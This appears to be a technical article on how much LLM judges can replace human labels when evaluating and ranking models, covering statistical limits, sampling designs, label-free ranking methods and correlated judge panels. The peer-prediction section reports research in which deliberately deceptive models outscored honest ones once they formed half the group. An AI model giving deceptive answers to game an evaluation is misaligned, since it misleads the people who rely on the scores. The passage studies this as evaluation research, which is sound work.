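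The limit is higher if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes a fraction ε as many, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could reduce it by a factor of at most four. For yes-or-no questions where the model is strictly better than the judge, the limit is only 1.125. The judge then accepts every wrong answer, so all its rejections are mistakes.

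Agreement with human labels alone is a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers, the judge agrees with the human labels 90.5% of the time and has zero bias. But it saves no labels, because its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. Evaluators should report p and q separately, since their average shows whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

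For pairwise votes, b is a win rate. Two evenly matched models each win half the time, and any useful judge agrees with voters more often than that, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. If the judge is equally accurate whichever model voters prefer, ρ² is (2r − 1)². Agreement of 85% would then multiply the effective number of votes by 1.96. But GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench fell to about 70% for models with similar win rates, which would multiply it by only 1.19.

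### What judges saved in practice

Dorner and colleagues measured ρ on real benchmarks and calculated the largest saving it would allow. On MMLU, they used one model's answers to grade another's. This could cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The possible saving was less than half even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, also a weaker model, and it was often much less than half.

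An experiment on MT-Bench compared GPT-4's verdicts on six models with the majority vote of human experts, leaving out ties. The factor by which GPT-4 could reduce the number of human labels needed came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the best model tested judged the worst one.

A judge that gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict provides more information. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. Using probabilities helped with every model, but the savings in human labels stayed below a factor of two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. The factor just exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

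The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades. The limit still applies to newer judges if the models they grade have improved as much.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to plan a study around the same quantity. If a study would need n* labels without a judge, it needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many verdicts the judge provides. For a study that would need 200 labels without a judge, 2,000 verdicts reduce the number to 65 when ρ² is 0.7, close to the minimum of 60. At the theorem's limit of one half, the minimum is 100 labels, and at the worked example's 0.19, it is 162. Researchers have to estimate ρ² from a pilot study first, and an overestimate would leave the main study with too few labels.

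The model being tested also has to answer thousands of extra questions for the judge to grade. This takes little compute when the questions are short, but a lot when each task takes an agent hours. Epoch AI had only 11 tasks when it tested models on its own work, so a judge would have had few extra answers to grade.

### Tasks that are easier to judge than to do

The clearest way around the limit is to use a judge that is much more accurate than the model it grades, which is possible if judging the task is easier than doing it. Dorner and colleagues discuss this case but don't test it. The table uses their formula to show how many labels 1,000 human labels would be worth with such a judge, assuming that p and q are equal.

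| Model's true score | Judge with p = q = 0.90 | Judge with p = q = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,780 | 8,590 |
| 70% | 2,490 | 7,380 |
| 90% | 1,640 | 3,730 |
| 95% | 1,340 | 2,440 |
| 98% | 1,140 | 1,600 |

A very accurate judge saves many human labels on tasks that models often fail. But as models improve, wrong answers become rare, and a growing share of the answers the judge rejects are correct. The judge therefore has to become more accurate to save as many labels as before.

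A model judge can be right 97% of the time, as GPT-5 was about whether programs would pass particular tests. But a computer can run those tests, so nobody needs a judge to save human labels there. A judge would be more valuable for reports, designs and advice, where it is much less clear that judging is easier than doing the work well.

Developers could also train a specialised evaluator. Dorner and colleagues mention this option for cases where training data is plentiful, but they don't test it either. The training requires trusted labels, which are scarce for frontier models. Labels on older models' answers are easier to get, but an evaluator trained on them may be less accurate on the mistakes of a new model.

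### Choosing which answers experts label

The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample. Evaluators can instead divide the questions into groups, called strata, and ask for more labels where the judge is less reliable. The limit still applies within each stratum, but a judge that is weaker than a model overall may be stronger than that model on some subjects.

Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, it saved a larger share of the labels within most subjects than it did overall, but never more than half. When those two models judged GPT-4, Claude saved more than half of the labels in six subjects and Llama did so in one.

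Choosing how many labels to take from each stratum can save many labels compared with a bad allocation, but it saves few compared with sampling every stratum at the same rate. Kim gives an example with two strata of 500 answers, in which ρ² is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The best plan takes 33 labels from the first and 61 from the second. A plan that takes 150 and 45 is no more precise, although it uses about twice as many labels. The largest saving Kim found over sampling both strata at the same rate was 12.9%, with ρ² at 0.8 and 0.1. With ρ² at 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%.

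Adaptive methods go further and choose which individual questions to label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model to predict where labels would reduce the uncertainty most. This method cut the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, equivalent to having 1.39 times as many labels. The gains were largest when labels were few. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines such selection with automatic predictions like those of a judge. The savings from selection and from automatic predictions may overlap, because both depend on predicting what the experts will decide.

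Choosing the sample carefully can also help evaluators check the judge. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues improved the precision of a measure of agreement between judges and experts by up to 41%.

Simple methods may be enough. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the automatic scores. Evaluators should add a statistical correction or adaptive selection only if the improvement justifies the full cost.

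### Voting sites that choose their matchups

Arena doesn't choose matchups at random either, because it shows new and leading models more often. Ordinary prediction-powered inference assumes random sampling, so it can give badly wrong results here. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces PP-Rank, a method that doesn't need this assumption. PP-Rank weights each vote by one divided by the probability that Arena would choose that matchup, so votes on rare matchups count for more. It then adds the judge's predictions on prompts without votes, with a tuned weight as before.

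More precise rankings would be useful. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have been anywhere from first to 29th, according to Sargent and colleagues.

One test of PP-Rank used ten models, 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge had seen. In nine cases out of ten, the site chose two of the five models that were leading at the time. Compared with a method that used only the votes, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 35.6%, which is equivalent to having 1.55 times as many votes. It recovered the exact order of all ten models in 35.7% of trials, compared with 28.6% for the votes alone.

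In 38% of trials with random matchups and no judge, the votes were enough to establish which model was best. Focusing the matchups on models that might still be best raised the share to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

The votes in this experiment came from a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, and the judge combined the scores of ten language models. Programs may agree with each other more than with people, so the savings could be smaller on a real site.

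A separate simulation measured how much money a site could save by showing expensive models less often without losing precision. The saving was 52.6% with a perfect judge, 14.3% with one halfway between perfect and uninformative, and almost nothing with an uninformative one. Sargent and colleagues also proved that a site must keep collecting votes on a matchup for its win-rate estimate to keep improving at the usual rate. Human preferences vary from vote to vote, and a fixed judge can't predict that variation.

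### Assuming limits on a judge's errors

Another way around the theorem is to accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's score and the judge's error rates together, but allows the error rates to vary only within bounds derived from the labelled sample. The bounds are wider when there are fewer labels. They stop the estimate from relying on implausible error rates that happen to fit a small sample.

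In principle, this assumption could save far more than half the labels. Someone who knew p and q exactly could estimate the true score from the judge's verdicts, and n labels plus N verdicts would be equivalent to n(1 + (N/n)ρ²) labels. In the earlier example, 1,000 labels and 100,000 verdicts would be equivalent to about 20,000 labels. This number keeps rising with more verdicts, so the factor-of-two limit does not apply.

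But a small mistake in the assumed rates causes an error that more verdicts can't remove. Suppose the evaluators assume that the judge accepts 90% of right answers when it really accepts 88%. With enough verdicts, their estimate of the model's score approaches 81.6% instead of its true value of 85%. That 3.4-point error is larger than many gaps between frontier models. Error rates from an older model may not apply to a new one, so evaluators can't safely reuse them.

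The practical version uses bounds instead of exact values and gains much less. Shen and colleagues tested it on detecting toxic comments and on estimating how often a model gives unsafe answers. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with tuned prediction-powered inference, which is like having 10% more labels. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. In the main tests, the judges were much larger than the models they graded (one with 70 billion parameters judged a model with 7 billion), so the results provide little evidence about judging a frontier model.

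### Finding the order without the scores

The theorem concerns how precisely evaluators can estimate a model's score, but ranking models requires only their order. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the prompts and takes every verdict from human votes or other recorded preferences. The language model's mistakes can waste votes but don't bias the result, because the method corrects for how often it picks each prompt.

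In each comparison, two imaginary gamblers start with $1 each. One bets that voters prefer model A, and the other bets that they prefer model B. Each vote increases one gambler's money and reduces the other's. A gambler who backs the worse model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the comparison stops when either gambler gets there. This takes fewer votes when the difference between the models is clearer.

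A sorting algorithm decides which models to compare. Ranking 46 models by comparing every pair would take 1,035 comparisons, but a standard method called merge sort needs little more than 200, because it compares each model with only a few others and infers the rest of the order.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on three existing sets of preferences. The table gives the results for the version based on quicksort, a similar sorting method. Agreement is the average share of preferences in each matchup that fit the ranking, and a random order would score 50%.

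| Preferences | Models | Share used | Agreement | Agreement of Bradley–Terry with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

These savings look much larger than the theorem allows because they are measured against using every available vote, including many that a ranking never needed. The language model's choice of prompts required fewer votes than random choice in only 57% to 59% of trials, so most of the saving comes from sorting and from stopping early.

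The method also saves votes by allowing more errors when two models are hard to separate, because putting nearly equal models in the wrong order hardly reduces the overall agreement. With this adaptive limit, quicksort used 9.7% of the LMArena votes, compared with 15.0% when every pair had the same error limit. But the top models on a frontier leaderboard are often nearly equal, and readers most want to know their order.

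## Can models be ranked with no answer key at all?

Statistical corrections reduce the number of trusted labels an evaluator needs, but they still require some. Several methods try to rank models without any, using only the models' own answers or verdicts. These methods rely on the fact that a question often has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two good models will often give the same answer because both are right, while a weak model's mistakes are less likely to match another model's answers.

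Suppose models 1, 2 and 3 answer 90%, 80% and 60% of questions correctly, their errors are independent, and no two give the same wrong answer. Models 1 and 2 then agree on 72% of questions, 1 and 3 on 54%, and 2 and 3 on 48%. Model 1 has the highest average agreement with the others and model 3 the lowest, so ranking the models by average agreement gives the correct order.

### The most common answer as the key

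The simplest method uses the answer that most models give to each question as the key. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) does this for labelling texts, replacing human labels with the majority vote of eleven language models. The method needs no training data, and the paper cites earlier studies in which a simple majority vote beat more complex methods when there were 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

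Grading by majority vote marks a model down whenever it is right and the majority is wrong. Suppose four models get the same 80 of 100 questions right and give the same wrong answers to the other 20. A fifth model gets 78 of the 80 right and 17 of the 20, so its true score is 95. Majority grading gives the first four models 100 and the fifth at most 81. A committee of models with the same weaknesses can therefore reverse a ranking, just as a single weak judge can.

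Free text needs an extra step because two summaries are almost never identical. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) builds a common answer from the fragments that occur most often across all the responses. In its example, three models give the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Ottawa, Ontario" and "Ottawa". The most frequent pairs of neighbouring letters come from "Ottawa", so "Ottawa" gets the highest similarity score, 0.50, followed by "Ottawa, Ontario" with 0.48 and "Toronto" with 0.12.

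### Three models at a time

Dhurandhar and colleagues use this method mainly as a baseline for their own, which compares models in groups of three. Each model judges the other two, and the one that both others vote against counts as the worst. The judge can be prompted to pick the better answer, but in most of the experiments a program checked which of the other two models gave answers closer to the judge's own.

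With the three models above, model 1 agrees more with model 2 than with model 3, so it votes against model 3. Model 2 also votes against model 3. Model 3 votes against model 2 but is outvoted. Two models wouldn't be enough, because each could only vote against the other.

The greedy version starts with any three models, drops the worst, adds the next model on the list, and repeats until none are left to add. The two that remain are ranked as the top two. It then runs the same process on the other models to find each next pair. It picks one of the top two at random as the best and uses that model to decide the order within each later pair. Each pass takes up to n comparisons and removes two models, so the total number of comparisons grows as O(n²). For 40 models, that is about 380 triplet comparisons.

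The full version compares every possible triplet, which costs O(n³), or 9,880 triplets for 40 models. It also gives more weight to judges that do well themselves. Every model k starts with a reputation r_k of 1. The program adds up the votes for model i over model j, weighted by reputation:

m_ij = (1/n) Σ_k y_ijk r_k

Here y_ijk is 1 if judge k prefers i to j, and 0 otherwise. Model i beats model j if m_ij is at least as large as m_ji. Each model's new reputation is the share of other models it beats. The program repeats these steps until the reputations stop changing, then sorts the models by reputation.

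### How far behind the worst model must be

Dhurandhar and colleagues proved that a triplet always identifies its worst model, k, if

a_k < a_i + a_j − 1 − m

The a's are the three models' accuracies, and m is the largest share of all questions on which any two of them give the same wrong answer. In the worst case, models i and j are both right on only a_i + a_j − 1 of the questions, so they agree on at least that share. Model k can agree with either of them on at most a_k + m. If a_k + m is less than a_i + a_j − 1, both vote against k. This condition means that k's error rate exceeds the sum of theirs by more than m.

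| Accuracies | m | a_i + a_j − 1 − m | Worst model | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Met |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Not met |
| 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.90 | Not met |

The third row resembles the top of a frontier leaderboard. The condition fails there even if the models never share a wrong answer.

But the method can still work when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient, not necessary. If the errors in the third row are independent and never the same, model 1 agrees with model 2 on 83.7% of questions and with model 3 on 82.8%. Model 1 therefore votes correctly on average, although such a small difference would need about 7,000 questions to be statistically significant. Shared errors are a bigger problem. If models 1 and 3 gave the same wrong answer on just 1% of questions, and were never both wrong otherwise,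 they would agree on 84% of questions. Model 1 would then vote against model 2 on average, and using more questions would make that wrong vote more likely.

### What happened in the tests

The main test used 40 models' summaries of news articles, written for Stanford's HELM. Dhurandhar and colleagues ranked random groups of 5 to 15 models and compared the results with a ranking based on reference summaries. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. The table gives the averages for 3,000 prompts.

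| Method | CNN/Daily Mail articles | XSum articles |
|---|---|---|
| Full triplet ranking | 0.889 | 0.879 |
| Greedy triplet ranking | 0.885 | 0.871 |
| Most common answer | 0.805 | 0.788 |

The greedy version did almost as well as the full one with far less computation. In a smaller test with ten models, both versions scored slightly higher than Prometheus-2, a language model built for judging (0.84 compared with 0.81), but the gaps were smaller than the variation between trials. When the models were close in quality, the triplet methods lost their advantage over using the most common answer.

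This test is easier than ranking frontier models by quality. The 40 models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, and all date from 2023 or earlier. The "true" ranking was based on how many word pairs each summary shared with a single reference summary, and the triplet judges used the same kind of measure. The results therefore show that the method can recover a ranking by word overlap, which isn't the same as a ranking by expert readers.

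A second test simulated multiple-choice answers from models of known accuracy. With only two options, the triplet methods and ranking by the most common answer all did very poorly, because models that got a question wrong all gave the same answer. Weak models therefore agreed with each other, which raised their rankings. With more options, ranking by the most common answer did very well, and the full triplet method was about as good. The triplet methods were more robust when the simulation randomly made some comparisons wrong.

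The third test was a real decision among four versions of a team's dialogue model. Three people chose the best reply to each of 100 prompts. The full triplet method ranked the versions in the same order as the people did, except that it swapped the middle two, which were close in quality. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random order of four models would do at least as well one time in six.

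### Estimating error rates without a key

The triplet method uses only which of two models a judge agrees with more. The exact amount of agreement contains more information. On a yes-or-no test with independent errors, the share of questions A_ij on which models i and j agree satisfies

2A_ij − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

Suppose models 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% on two-choice questions and make errors independently. Models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 58%, and models 2 and 3 on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2a_1 − 1)², where a_1 is model 1's accuracy. The square root is 0.8, so model 1 has an accuracy of 90%. The same method gives the other two accuracies, without an answer key.

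But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%, which fit the data equally well but reverse the ranking. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) proved a more general version of this result in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* and found the same ambiguity. They resolve it by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance. The failure of this assumption probably explains much of the trouble with two options in the multiple-choice simulation. In one set of runs, the best of 25 models was right only half the time, so the others did worse than chance on yes-or-no questions.

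The best-known method of this kind comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It was designed to estimate the error rates of people who record patients' histories when nobody knows the true facts. The model gives each observer a table of probabilities for how often they report each answer when each possible answer is true. The method usually starts with the majority vote as a provisional key and estimates every observer's table from it. It then uses the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is, re-estimates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

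The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that works equally well for model judges. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and the three judges have these error rates:

| | Flags a wrong answer | Flags a right answer | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 75% | 40% | Wrong |
| Judge 2 | 65% | 30% | Wrong |
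| Judge 3 | 90% | 20% | Right |

The probability that the answer is wrong and the judges give this combination of verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or about 0.010. The probability that it is right and they give the same verdicts is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.077. The answer therefore has an 89% chance of being right, although two of the three judges flagged it. Those two judges flag so many right answers that their flags are only weak evidence of an error.

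An evaluator can use the Dawid–Skene model to rank models in two ways. The evaluator can treat the models as the observers and rank them by their estimated accuracies, or treat model judges as the observers and score each model by the estimated share of its answers that are right.

Both uses depend on independent errors, and errors can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right on every question in the easy half of a test and on 60% of the hard half. Each is 80% accurate, so with independent errors both would be wrong on 4% of questions. In fact, both are wrong on 8%. The Dawid–Skene model has no term for difficulty, so on a yes-or-no test it would treat the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. Parisi and colleagues showed that their method can tolerate a small group of classifiers that all aim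 at the same wrong target. Passonneau and Carpenter note, though, that the Dawid–Skene model can't separate truth from error if too many observers are systematically wrong.

Dawid–Skene also needs a lot of data when judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. On a ten-point scale, it has to estimate 90 independent entries in each judge's table. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the order of the scores to reduce this to ten numbers per judge: one for how sharply the judge distinguishes good from bad, and nine for where it draws the lines between scores. Ahn proved that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. On three benchmarks, AGORA's scores correlated better with human ratings than those of any other method tested that combines scores. The humans rated single texts such as summaries, so the tests don't show how well AGORA would rank models.

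### Giving better judges more weight

For pairwise verdicts, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j))

The s's are the models' strengths, as before, and γ_k measures how sharply judge k distinguishes between them. If model i is stronger than j by 0.4, a judge with γ = 1 picks i 60% of the time, a judge with γ = 3 picks i 77% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.05 picks i barely more than 50% of the time.

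A program counts how often each judge preferred each model in each pair, with a tie as half a win for both sides, then adjusts the strengths and the γ's together until the observed verdicts are as probable as possible. Doubling every strength and halving every γ would change no prediction, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by making the strengths add up to zero and the γ's multiply to one. Reversing the sign of every strength and every γ would also change no prediction, so they require each γ to be positive, which amounts to assuming that the judges tend to prefer better models.

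A judge gets a high γ if its verdicts agree with the ranking fitted to all the judges' verdicts. Xu and colleagues warn that γ is therefore "not a measure of objective correctness". If most judges favour long answers, the fitted ranking will partly reflect length, and a judge that correctly ignores length may get a low γ.

### More data, more confidence, same mistake

Xu and colleagues' main criticism of ordinary Bradley–Terry rankings is that treating all judges alike can produce wrong rankings that look more certain as data accumulates. In their simulations with judges of different quality, the judge-aware 95% confidence intervals for the models' strengths contained the true value about 95% of the time, however many comparisons there were. The unweighted intervals contained it less often, and more comparisons made this worse because the intervals shrank around estimates that had settled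 on the wrong values.

In these simulations, every judge was equally likely to see every pair of models. With enough data, the unweighted method would then rank the models correctly, because a stronger model wins more of its comparisons overall, but it would misestimate the gaps between them. When judges see different pairs, the order can also be wrong. Suppose A is 2 points stronger than C and B is 1 point stronger than C, but only a poor judge (γ = 0.1) compares A with C, and only a better judge (γ = 1) compares B with C. A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 73%, so the unweighted method ranks B above A, and more verdicts make that order look more certain. The judge-aware model can correct the order only if the two judges also compare some of the same pairs.

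The best evidence on real data comes from early Chatbot Arena conversations, which ten model judges compared again. Across 20 models, the judge-aware ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, and the unweighted ranking had one of 0.970. Both correlations are high partly because the models range from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. The judge-aware ranking put GPT-4 first, in line with the general view at the time, while the unweighted ranking put it third. However, GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.003, and their confidence intervals were almost identical, so the judges did not clearly establish which was better. On MT-Bench, both methods put the five models in the published order.

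Xu and colleagues also collected new data on 45 models from 18 judges. With few comparisons, the judge-aware ranking was closer to its final version than the unweighted ranking was to its own. They then applied both methods to six weaker judges and two stronger ones, and compared the results with the judge-aware ranking from the full data. Rho was 0.92 for the judge-aware method and 0.83 for the unweighted one. These tests measure stability rather than accuracy, because neither used a human ranking as the target, and the target in the second test came from one of the two methods being compared.

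In the mixed group, the two judges that the researchers had labeled strong in advance received the highest γ's, 3.5 and 2.9. Both are from Moonshot AI. They may well be better judges, but two related models with similar preferences would also agree with each other's verdicts, which could raise both γ's. The statistical model assumes that judges' errors are independent once their γ's are known, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

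### Scoring answers by what they predict

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers use it to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer a question. A small separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer (the target) is, first on its own and then after seeing another model's answer (the source). The source's score is

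log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 1% to 4%, the source earns the natural log of 4, or about 1.4 points. It loses points if it makes the target's answer harder to predict. Each model's total combines its points across every pairing and every expert. The expert never has to decide whether an answer is correct. The reasoning is that a model that understands a problem can help predict even other models' mistakes, but a good answer is hard to predict with help from a model that doesn't understand the problem.

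Qiu and colleagues proved that honest answers are then the best strategy if everyone else is honest and all the models share the same background beliefs. With many varied models and experts, this remains approximately true even when their beliefs differ. The theorem applies to models that try to maximise this score, and today's models haven't trained on it, so experiments are needed to show whether the method can rank them.

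In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters acted as the expert for the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, which answered 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas. Even with this weak expert, the larger models tended to score higher, as expected. The method worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

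The results for individual answers are weaker, and a smaller expert did better than a larger one. When models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, the scores from a 7B expert had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, so right answers tended to get slightly lower scores. The correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert and 0.24 with an ordinary 7B judge asked directly about quality. Qiu and colleagues also found that peer prediction detects deliberately deceptive answers better when the expert is much weaker than the models it scores. They suggest that a strong expert can already work out what the target will answer, so the source's answer makes little difference.

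This is promising for frontier models, which are stronger than any available judge, but three sizes of one model are far easier to rank than several leading models a point apart. The scores also depend on how many of the models are deceptive. With four models and a 7B expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when they were in the minority and higher when they made up half the group or more. This was less of a problem with a much smaller expert. Computation is a further obstacle for a large leaderboard, because every model has to be paired with every other on every question. With 200 models, that is about 40,000 calculations per question for each expert.

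### Alarms that need no labels

A more modest aim than ranking models is to check whether the judges can be trusted. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is right, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 answers, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one judge has made 15 or more, and they can't both be 90% accurate. We can conclude this without an answer key and without assuming that the judges' errors are independent.

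*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this logic to verdicts with more than two options. The evaluator sets a minimum standard, for example that each judge must be right more than half the time on every type of verdict. A program then checks, for every possible mix of true verdicts, whether both judges could meet the standard. If no mix allows it, the program raises an alarm, which is never false.

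In the published example, two graders judge 25 comparisons from MT-Bench as a win for either model or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off. But the published counts are consistent with an answer key under which both graders meet the standard, with 4 wins for the first model, 16 for the second and 5 ties. One grader would be right on 75%, 62.5% and 60% of these groups, respectively, and the other on 100%, 100% and 60%. The general logic is sound, but this pair of graders shouldn't have triggered the alarm.

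An alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault. The absence of an alarm is even less informative, because two judges that make the same mistakes never disagree. An evaluator who doubts an answer key can add it as one more judge. An alarm would then show that the key and the judges can't all be good, but not which of them is wrong.

### A shared opinion

Suppose nine models give one answer to a question and a tenth gives another. The evaluator sees the same ten answers whether the nine are right or the tenth is. Neither more questions of the same kind nor a better formula helps, because nothing in the answers distinguishes the two cases. These methods can identify only the models' consensus and how closely each model follows it.

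Models can agree even when no single answer is correct. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models questions with many equally valid answers. When the question called for a tree, 95% of the replies were "oak". A method that rewards agreement would give a model a lower score for answering "beech".

Agreement is still useful evidence on questions that have a right answer, but it gets weaker as the questions get harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions where all eight candidate answers were the same. Between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three ordinary benchmarks, compared with 79% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. Outside information helped to distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. When the researchers retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer on the ordinary benchmarks and asked again, the wrong answers changed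 14% to 27% of the time and the right ones 3% to 6%.

A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of the same finance questions. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it would also have kept 60% of the wrong answers.

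The amount of agreement needed to show that an answer is right depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proved that if errors are spread evenly over at least L wrong answers, any answer with more than 1/L of the votes must be right. More than a third of the votes is therefore enough when there are three equally common wrong answers, but even a nearly unanimous vote proves nothing when there is only one. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, L was typically between 1.3 and 1.5, so certainty would have required roughly 67% to 75% of the votes, and many questions would have required more.

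An evaluator who treats the shared opinion as correct has to assume that most of the models or judges do better than chance, and that shared errors are too rare to change the order. The first assumption is usually reasonable for frontier models, at least on questions that weren't chosen because models fail them. The second is much harder to defend. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 3.7% of the finance items, about 3.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. When the leading models are nearly tied, a ranking without labels may put the most typical model first and mark down a better one for the questions that only it got right.

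## Does adding more judges help?

Taking the majority verdict or average score of several model judges helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, but language models make many of the same ones.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved that a group can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct, and each voter is independently right with probability p. If p is above 50%, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If p is below 50%, a larger group is less likely to be right. With p at 70%, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 90% with nine.

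Independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this premise "notoriously violated". In *Jury Theorems* they argue that it is also in tension with competence, because voters become competent by learning from good evidence, often the same evidence. Language models are an extreme case, because they train on much of the same text.

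Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items. The other fifth have a tempting wrong answer, and each judge is right on only 20% of those. A single judge is right 68% of the time overall, a panel of three 74% and a panel of nine 79%. No panel, however large, can exceed 80%, because the majority nearly always picks the tempting answer when there is one. Dietrich and Spiekermann's revised theorem describes this kind of case, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

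### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey sampling measures how much information a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. Interviewing nine people from one household tells a pollster less than interviewing nine strangers, and the formula gives the number of strangers who would be equally informative. For k judges it is

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

To find φ, an evaluator marks each item 1 if a judge gets it wrong and 0 if the judge gets it right, then averages the correlation between two judges' marks over all pairs of judges. If φ is 0, k judges are worth k votes, but if φ is 1, they always fail together and are worth only one. The formula works because averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, while averaging correlated errors divides it only by the effective number of votes.

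Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Doubling the panel to 18 with the same correlation would raise this to 2.35. Even an infinite panel would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

The value of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened in a short story. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The panel also judged 1,000 pairs of answers from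 RewardBench.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected from independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row comes from a simulation in which each judge made its usual kinds of mistakes at its usual rates, but independently of the others. On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points below the simulated one. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others, which accounted for only 7% of the shortfall. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so he would have missed items that are hard for models but easy for people.

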